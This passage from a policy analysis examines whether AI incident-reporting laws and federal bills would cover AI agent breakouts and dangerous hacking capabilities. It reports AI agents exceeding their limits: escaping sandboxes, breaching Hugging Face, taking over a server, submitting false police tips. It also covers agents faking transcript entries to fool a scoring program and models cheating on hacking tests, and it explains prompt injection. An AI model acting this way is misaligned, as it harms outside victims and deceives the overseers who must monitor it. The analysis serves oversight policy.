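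Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly committee hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The officials' conclusion is most open to challenge under the description based on deception, because that description requires no injury. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. The investigators found that agents had faked entries in some of the transcripts. The exception for evaluations might not have helped OpenAI, since it covers only tests designed to draw out deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking.

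Even so, the faked entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials. The agents also seem to have been concerned mainly with a scoring program they believed would read their transcripts, and it is debatable whether that program counts as one of OpenAI's controls. A state lawyer could make the argument, but would also have to show that the deception itself materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Snow's answer was reasonable given what he knew in August and would probably hold up against the later evidence.

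SB 53 also requires less than the EU code when a model copies its own weights. If Larch's model copied itself to a rented server, Larch would have to report it in California only if somebody was hurt or the model had deceived Larch in a sufficiently dangerous way.

In California, a large developer that fails to make a required report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to Wilson Sonsini, a developer can choose to comply with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's requirements if the state has designated that standard as equivalent or stricter. A future federal reporting duty could therefore replace California's for companies that prefer it.

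### New York and Illinois

Fischer and Presta say that the RAISE Act and SB 315 both shorten the deadline to 72 hours. They describe the definition of a reportable incident in both as essentially the same as California's, and conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, likewise told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

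New York's legislature originally approved a broader definition of a reportable safety incident, covering those that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press. The bill mentioned models that act without a user's request and models that escape. A spokesman for its sponsor in the state senate said that it could include events that had not yet led to harm. The Hugging Face attack would have had a fair chance of qualifying under that wording. The definition that Fischer and Presta describe is closer to California's, so New York's short deadline does not apply to much of what the original bill would have covered.

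The table applies each set of rules to the Hugging Face breach, again counting from 20 July. It treats the New York and Illinois laws as if they had already taken effect.

| Rules | Closest trigger | Deadline | Date due | Report required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious harm to property | Without undue delay | No fixed date | Probably |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July | Yes, if the Act applies |
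| California, SB 53 | Deception of the developer | 15 days | 4 August | No, according to state officials |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | 23 July | Probably not |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | 23 July | Probably not |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these dates, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference in this case. The three states would have required a report only under a different definition of the incident.

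### Why the threshold is high

Late changes to California's SB 53 narrowed its definition of a critical safety incident by limiting certain categories to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for a committee of the California Assembly (2025). The changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The analysis attributes the changes to an effort to "address opposition concerns".

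That opposition had already defeated a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Eight members of Congress from California had urged Newsom to intervene, calling the dangers behind the bill "hypothetical". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then accepted SB 53, a narrower law that Newsom was willing to sign. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but since the Hugging Face breach they have publicly called for strengthening SB 53.

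Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote the vetoed bill and was running for Congress at the time. But the claim is plausible, because SB 1047's reporting trigger, much like the one in New York's original bill, was an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

There were also better reasons for a high threshold than the need for votes. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, the sponsors added a revenue threshold to the definition of a large developer to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. A state emergency office has a similar interest in avoiding reports it cannot use. Its job is to respond to disasters, and it could have done little with a report about an incomplete visa form or an agent that fetched a public file.

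The legislators were also writing for future models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the thresholds for an incident report when SB 53 passed. Because the law was aimed at catastrophes that no existing model could cause, it was bound to produce few reports at first. The legislators seem to have expected serious harm to reveal which models were dangerous. In 2026, the warnings came instead from break-ins that injured nobody. After the breach, Newsom's office defended SB 53 by saying that its designers had meant it to be updated as threats evolved.

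## Defining a breakout as a reportable event

Most existing AI laws require a report only after death, injury or comparable harm. A law could instead define a reportable event by what the agent did. NIST, the NSA and CISA published a definition of this kind for voluntary use in October 2026, and a bill in Congress contains another that would be binding.

### Control incidents and near misses

The agencies' ten key practices, dated 16 October, centre on control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such an event counts even if it affects no one outside the developer.

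"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. One adversarial source is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. Another is a backdoor, which someone plants in a model to make it misbehave when it receives a particular signal. According to National Law Review, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so these are not primarily control incidents. The distinction makes sense for engineers, who need to search for an attacker in these cases but look more closely at the model when an action was uninstructed.

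The exclusion makes less sense from the victim's point of view. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls it a blind spot. A company that loses its customer records to an agent needs a warning whether or not somebody steered the agent. This objection applies more strongly to a future reporting law than to a guide on how to run tests safely.

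The word "significant" excludes trivial departures, such as an agent opening a file in the wrong folder, but it also leaves much to the operator's judgement.

The operator's policies can be explicit or implicit. Including implicit policies helps with cases like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, where Claude's instructions did not expressly forbid it to submit forms. Hardly any company would write down a rule against inventing evidence in a homicide case, but the rule is surely implied. In a binding law, though, "implicit" would let a developer decide afterward what its unwritten policy had been. The definition also depends on limits the operator chooses, so a developer that gives its agents very wide permissions could have fewer control incidents than a stricter developer with the same model.

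A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, discovers that its sandbox was connected to the internet for a week but that no agent used the connection. Larch would have a near miss to share, even though no agent did anything wrong.

Three of the ten practices concern reporting. Developers should notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, including those the agents only used to reach another target. After the Hugging Face attack, that would have included Organization 1 and Modal's customer. Developers should also give the victims' security staff timelines and transcripts. Once they have met their legal duties, they should voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The last practice, according to The Vanguard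 USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

The agencies also want developers to keep the evidence needed for an investigation, including a record of the actions their controls blocked. That record matters for near misses because a blocked attempt may leave no other trace.

None of this is compulsory. National Law Review predicts that the practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and that the two definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A developer that ignored them might therefore later be held liable in court, but the government would still not have received a report.

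### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make reporting a federal duty. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party, and the bill went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science.

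The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined AI package could be ready for a House vote in December.

The duty to report incidents would apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. It would cover four kinds of "critical safety incident":

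- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California's law does.
- A developer loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to produce it does not count.

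The developer would have to report such an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The report would have to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The Commerce Department official who runs the system could require more by regulation.

California's law has almost the same list, but it requires death or bodily injury before stolen weights or a loss of control count, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The bill omits those conditions, which is its most important change for breakouts. It would also bar states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations on frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this ban is aimed at, so the federal list could become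 the only one in the country.

Much would then depend on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The term could cover every case in which a developer's agent acts outside its limits, or only cases in which the developer can no longer direct the model or shut it down.

A developer arguing for the narrow reading could point to the definition of catastrophic risk, which mentions a model "evading control" of its developer or user. A court might infer that Congress used different words in the trigger because it meant something different. The trigger also refers to losing control of a model, whereas a breakout usually involves some running copies of a model whose weights the developer still holds. The government could answer that the sponsors removed the injury requirement from this trigger, presumably because they wanted reports before anyone was hurt. On the narrow reading,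 the trigger would apply to very few events, probably emergencies that the government already knew about.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an earlier proposal on similar grounds. It objected that there is no agreed method for evaluating loss of control, and that the phrase "critical safety incident" recalls CIRCIA, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. The sponsors could avoid much of this problem by defining the term in the bill. Their rule-making section lets the Commerce official set the format and procedure for reports but does not mention defining what triggers them.

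A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is more explicit. Rep. Moran, a Republican and its only sponsor, introduced it in June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It would require a report within seven days when a model's behaviour shows that it is attempting to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to systems. Because the attempt need not succeed, a developer might have to report an agent that tried and failed to leave its sandbox.

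Moran's bill also has a narrow exception for tests. It applies only if the behaviour arises solely from a test designed to elicit it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would do something similar once deployed. Because of the last condition, a developer claiming the exception would have to predict how its own model would behave in deployment.

### Four cases

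The table applies the agencies' definition and the FRONTIER Act to two real cases and two hypothetical ones. In the first hypothetical case, an agent at Larch exploits a flaw to leave its sandbox and reaches another server on Larch's network, where a monitoring program shuts it down within minutes. In the second, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, and a Larch agent that reads the page sends Larch's files to the outsider.

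| Case | Control incident? | Deciding words | Critical safety incident? | Deciding words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | "Uninstructed", since OpenAI had told the agents to attack practice targets | Probably | "Loss of control" |
| 20 visa forms | Probably | "Significant" | Probably not | "Loss of control" |
| Escape stopped inside Larch's network | Probably, and otherwise a near miss | "Significant" | Doubtful | "Loss of control" |
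| Agent steered by an outsider | No | "Uninstructed" | Arguable | "Loss of control", or "unauthorized access" if the files include model weights |

The breach would probably qualify even on a fairly narrow reading. The agents had entered Hugging Face eight days before OpenAI's own alarm went off, and a company can hardly control something it does not know is happening. OpenAI could still argue that it never lost control of its models because it was able to stop the tests once it decided to.

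A trigger that used the word "sandbox" might have caused more disputes. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, the consultant Jen Waltz said that the sandbox "worked exactly as designed" and that the environment around it had failed. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, instead described "a sandbox with a hole". A developer reluctant to report could have quoted Waltz to argue that the trigger had not been met. The agencies and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act avoided this by referring to control.

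In the visa case, Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice form, so its submissions to the real website were uninstructed. Hoefer thinks the case looks a lot like a control incident. It is less clear whether it was significant, because the State Department processed none of the applications. A single submission would probably not be significant, but twenty suggest a recurring fault, which is a reason to judge repeated events together.

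Another OpenAI case shows that the term "uninstructed" can be hard to apply even when no attacker is involved. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that the case involved Irregular, the outside firm in Anthropic's first three incidents, and much the same mix-up between a fictional target and a real domain. The model exploited the real site as if it were part of the exercise. OpenAI could argue that the agent followed its instructions. Those instructions were probably implicitly limited to practice systems, but the duty to report a hacked website should not depend on settling that question.

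The two definitions could easily give different results for Larch's internal escape. The agent defeated a security measure, which counts as a control incident if the action was significant. But Larch stopped the agent within minutes, so the company would have a good argument under the FRONTIER Act that it never lost control.

In the last case, "loss of control" works better than "uninstructed", because Larch has lost control of its agent to an outsider. The agencies' exclusion matters little if the outsider steals only from Larch, which would then be the victim of an ordinary cyber incident and might have to report it under CIRCIA. But if the outsider uses Larch's agent to break into a water utility, CIRCIA would require the utility to report, and a law that copied the agencies' definition would exempt Larch.

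### A flood of reports

AI agents exceed their limits often enough that a broad reporting trigger could overwhelm the agency receiving the reports. A TechRadar article counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and put the likely total at more than 80. A small office could handle 80 reports over that period, or about 20 a month, but a legal duty would bring in many more because these are only the cases that companies found and published.

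The number of reportable events could grow quickly under Moran's trigger, which includes attempts. If one in a million of the roughly 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widened search contained an attempt to get round a safeguard, the company would have about 481 events to report. At one in 10,000, it would have about 48,100, more than twice the number of reports that CISA expected from all covered entities in an average year under CIRCIA. Nobody has published the true rate, which would depend heavily on what counted as an attempt.

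Grouping events by cause would considerably reduce the number of reports. SC Media reports that Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to a single issue in one test scenario. One report on that issue, with a list of the affected runs, would have been more useful than a separate report on each run. One report rather than 700 would likewise have been enough for the Hugging Face attack.

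Software could also help sort reports. *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, suggests exploring language models for processing near-miss reports. That is reasonable for accidents involving vehicles or construction workers, but for AI breakouts people would need to check the models' output, because the agents that helped Wijk and colleagues read OpenAI's transcripts made mistakes.

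### Missed warnings

A narrow trigger would spare the agency most of this work but could miss the events that give the earliest warning. OpenAI had at least three such events before the attack on Hugging Face: the unauthorised internet access in May, the network scanning in June and the takeover of the package server in July. None of them injured anyone or caused a large loss.

Hoefer argues that near misses can also reveal recurring weaknesses that a single accident cannot. For instance, a regulator with reports from several developers might notice that package servers were a common way out of sandboxes, while each developer would know only about its own incidents.

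The case for near-miss reporting is weaker if companies cannot agree on what a near miss is. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real of Leiden University found the term unclear even in ordinary cybersecurity. They proposed four categories based on whether a human or a system intervened and whether the intervention was active or passive. Their scheme would at least distinguish an agent caught by an engineer from one caught by an automatic control.

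Moran's bill has a related rule for near misses. It would require a report if a serious incident was reasonably likely and was prevented only by luck or somebody else's action, not by the developer's own safeguards. If Larch's monitoring program stops an agent, the event would not be a near miss, though it might still be reportable as an attempt. If the agent gets out and then stops by chance, the event would be a near miss, provided that the likely harm was grave enough.

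This is a sensible way to choose among near misses, because luck can't be relied on to stop the next agent. The threshold is still high, since the harm must have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety. The police website's spam filter, an outside safeguard, caught Claude's false tip, but one false tip would not meet that threshold.

### Unknown causes in the first hours

The developer may not know for days why an agent acted as it did. After the Hugging Face breach, outside investigators spent six days on site before they could identify the agents' probable purpose. A reporting trigger that depended on that purpose would have been almost useless on the first day.

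To classify an action as "uninstructed", the developer has to rule out an attacker, which can be difficult, but does not have to make a finding about purpose. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts may not capture prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also noted that an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. A developer could spend a week looking for hidden instructions and still not know whether it had a control incident.

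The deception trigger in the FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. The developer would have to judge whether a false log entry was a deliberate attempt to mislead staff or an ordinary error and, if it was deliberate, whether it increased the risk of a catastrophe.

A first report could instead describe what the developer can observe, such as which systems the agent entered, what permissions it had and whether it is still running. The developer would then explain the cause in an update. Both bills would allow this. The FRONTIER Act lets developers amend their reports, while Moran's bill requires updates and directs the Commerce Department to design the system for cases where the facts are incomplete. But if the definition of a reportable event still includes the cause, as the agencies' definition does, a developer can wait to file until it knows the cause.

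### Severity levels, summaries and urgent reports

Three remedies could reduce the flood without losing the warnings. OpenAI's experience between May and July gives a rough test of each.

One option is to require urgent reports only when an agent makes unauthorised contact with an outside system. This is easy to check, and it covers the events that put other organisations in danger. About half of the disclosed incidents had reached an outside party, according to TechRadar. The share among all breakouts is probably much lower, because victims and journalists can discover an outside contact but not an escape that stays on the developer's own network. The rule could therefore cut the number of urgent reports by far more than half.

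The rule has to include the word "unauthorised", since many agents use the internet legitimately. Even then, it would treat an incomplete visa form as urgent. It would have covered the agents that reached the internet in May, but not the scanning of OpenAI's internal network in June or the server takeover in July, because both happened inside the company.

Periodic summaries are a way to collect near misses that takes less work. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would send the government a summary about every three months. The summary would cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, but the bill does not require a list of near misses. A developer could leave out a harmless escape because it saw no risk of 50 deaths.

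Quarterly summaries are also slow. If OpenAI had reported near misses by calendar quarter, the events of May and June would have appeared after 30 June, possibly before the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. The server takeover of 5 July would not have appeared until after 30 September. Quarterly summaries would suit research into recurring faults, but an agency could not rely on them to prevent an attack.

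A law could require the server takeover to be reported sooner by setting a deadline for each level of severity. The agencies advise developers to score the severity of incidents. The level should reflect what might have happened as well as what did, and CNA recommends prioritizing near misses by how severe the outcome could have been. The takeover did little actual damage, since OpenAI lost the use of one server for a short time, but the potential damage was serious because OpenAI was running many agents that were good at hacking and was about to restart them.

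Severity levels have a weakness, because the developer assigns them. It has a reason to choose a low one, and even an honest developer can misjudge an event, as OpenAI did with the agents' message board. Companies would also need a common scale, or one developer might rate an event as serious and another might rate the same event as moderate. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents.

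A law could leave less to the developer's judgement by tying the highest level to facts, such as unauthorised contact with an outside system. Another such fact would be an agent, or an unknown intruder in a test environment, gaining administrator control of a machine. On 5 July OpenAI's responders knew that somebody had administrator control of the package server, but they did not yet know who or why. With a 24-hour deadline, that fact alone would have required an urgent report before OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. With the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, the report could have arrived on 8 July, the day the agents first reached the internet in that round of tests.

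## Reporting an exploit capability before any harm

A model's ability to write exploits develops during training, and the developer learns of it only by testing. The ability therefore can't be dated to a particular day, as an agent's escape from its sandbox can. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, finds in June that its model can take over a company's network, the model may already have been able to in May.

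A finding that a model has a dangerous exploit capability is an estimate. It depends on the test tasks, the tools the model has, the number of attempts and how much computing power the developer uses for each attempt, so two honest teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

The report itself needs protection, because the evidence behind a score may include working exploits for software that millions of people use. A thief who read the report would also learn which model is worth stealing. A law that requires developers to report capabilities therefore has to specify how they measure them and who may see the evidence.

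### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a practice corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

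The institute then received a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. The new checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that the checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that simulation before. A law that required reports only for newly named models would not have covered this improvement.

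The number of tokens a model can use also affects the result. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks, and the models were still improving at that limit. On a separate set of shorter tasks, it allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that cap, and all six every time without it. A developer that wanted a low score could therefore test its model with fewer tokens.

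The AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, because its tests used simulated networks with no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. In July the institute also reported, in *Updates on AISI's work*, cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may be worse at the intended task than its score suggests, although finding the shortcut can also take hacking skill.

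Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. Three successes in ten give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the true success rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported GPT-5.5's result on "The Last Ones" as 2 in 10, while the institute's May post reported 3 in 10. That difference could easily be chance, yet the model would have met a legal threshold of, say, 25 per cent on one result and missed it on the other.

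### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra shows how long a developer can take to reach a conclusion. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

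On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. By 1 September the company believed that Astra met the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the first model at that level. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

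Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen test material during training, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

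If a duty to report within seven days had begun on 6 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, the report would have been due on 13 August, three weeks before the release. If the duty had begun on 1 September, when OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the report would have been due on 8 September, five days after the release.

The earlier date is better. OpenAI's August finding led it to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. If a result makes a company change how it handles a model, the government should probably hear about it. An even earlier start, at the first surprising score, would produce reports about faulty tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned in its slides for NIST's May workshop against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. That is a good reason to allow time for a full report,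 but a short notice that a company cannot rule out a dangerous capability requires much less analysis.

A legal duty to report would not have brought the news any sooner in this case, because OpenAI voluntarily told the public on 7 August and said it would work with government agencies on testing. But another developer could have spent those 26 days confirming its result in private and then released the model.

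### Representative Moran's bill

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require some capabilities to be reported before anyone misuses them. The bill, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, covers capabilities that could significantly help or speed up hacking attacks on major software, critical infrastructure, industrial equipment or digital services that many people rely on. The attacks would have to be large, fast or sophisticated enough to pose a possible serious risk to national security or public safety.

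Under the bill, a hacking ability is reportable even if no attack has occurred. This includes an ability that a developer finds in a test, because the bill's exception for tests covers only evasive behaviour. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act lists only events as critical safety incidents (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026).

The threshold is probably well below OpenAI's Critical level, because a capability that "could" help attackers is enough. OpenAI has treated some models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, and several of those might already meet the threshold. If so, Astra was probably reportable before 6 August. Commerce could handle a report on almost every frontier model, since there are few developers. But it would need comparable test results to notice that one model was far more dangerous than the last.

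A developer would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity "has occurred". TheEXACT phrase "has occurred" suits an escape much better than a capability. OpenAI could have argued on 6 August that being unable to rule something out is not the same as believing it. The bill's low threshold weakens that argument, because OpenAI could have doubted that Astra was Critical and still believed that it could help attackers.

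Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and the chairs of six committees within 48 hours, but only if a report showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Otherwise, read literally, the bill gives Commerce 30 days to pass on supplementary reports but sets no deadline for the first report. This may be a drafting mistake, but it matters for capability reports because the danger is often serious without being imminent. Congress might not hear about a model like Astra until the developer had sent a supplementary report. The list of recipients also omits the chairs of the homeland security committees, which oversee CISA.

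Moran introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. According to PolicyRisk, a private website that tracks legislation, he was its only sponsor until two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, joined him in August. The House had not voted on it by late August. In the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that the government needs "a reliable window" into models that are developing dangerous capabilities. He said the bill would provide one without dictating how companies innovate.

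The window would work only if developers looked for these capabilities, and the bill does not require them to test for any. Larch could avoid knowing about its model's hacking ability by never measuring it. If Larch did run a test, it would have to report the capability and when it was discovered, but not the number of attempts, the token budget, the agent's tools or the safeguards Larch had switched off. Commerce could require these details, and it should, because a score means little without them.

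The duty also applies only to models that Commerce has designated. The bill directs the department to give particular weight to whether a model has the reportable capabilities when it sets the thresholds for designation. Commerce might therefore need to know that a model can hack before its developer has a duty to report it. The department could avoid this problem by using a threshold based on computing power, which the bill allows.

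### The 2023 order and its voluntary successor

An earlier federal duty used such a threshold. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Its interim threshold for most models was 10²⁶ operations in training. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and their safety test results, including whether a model could find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

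A developer can estimate the computing power before training begins, so the duty applied without anyone first having to decide that a model was dangerous. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Quarterly reports would have been too slow for a case like Astra, because a result from early August might have reached the government after the September release. The rule never became final, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

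In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a different plan in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. A dual-use capability, such as hacking skill, can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Developers and outside researchers would send evidence of such capabilities to a government coordinator, which would pass important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to prepare defences. Biden's order had concentrated on collecting information, but this plan also covered who would use it.

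The Trump administration's replacement is voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can submit a model for a classified test of its hacking ability. If the model passes a threshold, they give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. A White House official said agencies had finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

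The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. A reporting duty would be less restrictive, since a developer could file its report and release the model without waiting for permission, but the duty would still need a basis in some other law.

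California has something closer to a capability report. Its law provides a confidential channel to the state for large developers' summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Counsel Stack. But a developer could find a strong hacking ability in a model, conclude that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the law covers, and leave it out of the summary.

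### Telling software makers about the flaws

A report on Astra's capability would not have fixed the two zero-days that the model found in testing. The software's maintainers needed the details of those flaws, and OpenAI said it was in the process of telling them.

Software makers already have a procedure for receiving such details, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder privately gives the maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The maker confirms the flaw and releases a fix before either of them publishes the details. Many finders set a deadline so that the maker cannot ignore them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, normally allows 90 days. If a flaw affects several products, an outside coordinator can help their makers release fixes together. EU law also requires the maker to report the flaw to the authorities if a malicious actor has exploited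 it.

This procedure developed when finding flaws was slow. At a House hearing in June, Rep. Andy Ogles, the subcommittee chair, said that finding a serious unknown flaw in widely used software had until recently taken skilled researchers months (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). By then, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These discoveries make users safer only once someone has written a fix and the users have installed it.

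Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in software made by Quill, the hypothetical firm, and Quill can fix ten a week. After 90 days it will have fixed about 130. If the finder then publishes everything, attackers will learn of about 870 unfixed flaws. If the finder waits, Quill's customers will remain exposed to anyone else who has a similar model.

Waiting is risky because other models catch up quickly. The UK institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Quill would need nearly two years to fix all 1,000 flaws, so it would do better to fix the most dangerous ones first. The finder could help by grouping flaws with the same cause and suggesting fixes.

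To give defenders a head start, Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview with roughly 50 organisations, then expanded access to about 200 in June. This helps large companies that have security staff, but a lot of widely used software depends on a few volunteers, who may receive many more reports without any more time to deal with them. The June order also directed the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. A clearinghouse could remove duplicate reports and direct help to overworked maintainers.

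CISA is working on how users install security updates. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that CISA linked its June directive on these updates to AI speeding up the discovery and exploitation of flaws. But users cannot install an update until the software's maker has produced one.

A capability report could usefully include how many flaws the model found, how many the software makers confirmed and how many they fixed. It should normally leave out the technical details, because a central file on unfixed flaws would be as tempting a target as ENISA's platform. Software makers may also distrust some government recipients. The NSA, for example, helps run the voluntary testing scheme, but it also breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, so it has a reason to want some flaws left unfixed.

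### The developer's own threshold

The simplest trigger for a capability report would be a model reaching a threshold in the developer's own policy. OpenAI already had a definition of Critical, a team testing for it and a process for deciding whether a model met it, so a law could have required a report without creating a new test. The developer also has the best evidence of what its model can do.

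But a company that writes its own threshold can raise it. It could also keep the wording and interpret "many" systems or "hardened" targets more strictly when a report would be inconvenient. A cautious company with a lower threshold would have to report sooner than a careless competitor with a similar model. The law could reduce these problems by requiring developers to publish their thresholds and give notice before changing them. It could also set a minimum standard and require a report as soon as a developer can no longer rule out that a model has reached it.

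### A standard test

If every developer used the same test under the same conditions, a government could compare the results. Those conditions would have to include a minimum token budget and require safeguards to be switched off, or a developer could get a low score by testing a restricted version of its model.

Public tests become outdated so quickly that a statutory threshold based on one could be obsolete before the reporting duty took effect. Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's first simulation in April and the second by May. Without the token cap, the best models succeeded so often on the separate set of shorter tasks that the institute could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle. In November 2025 it had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the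 next two leading models exceeded that trend.

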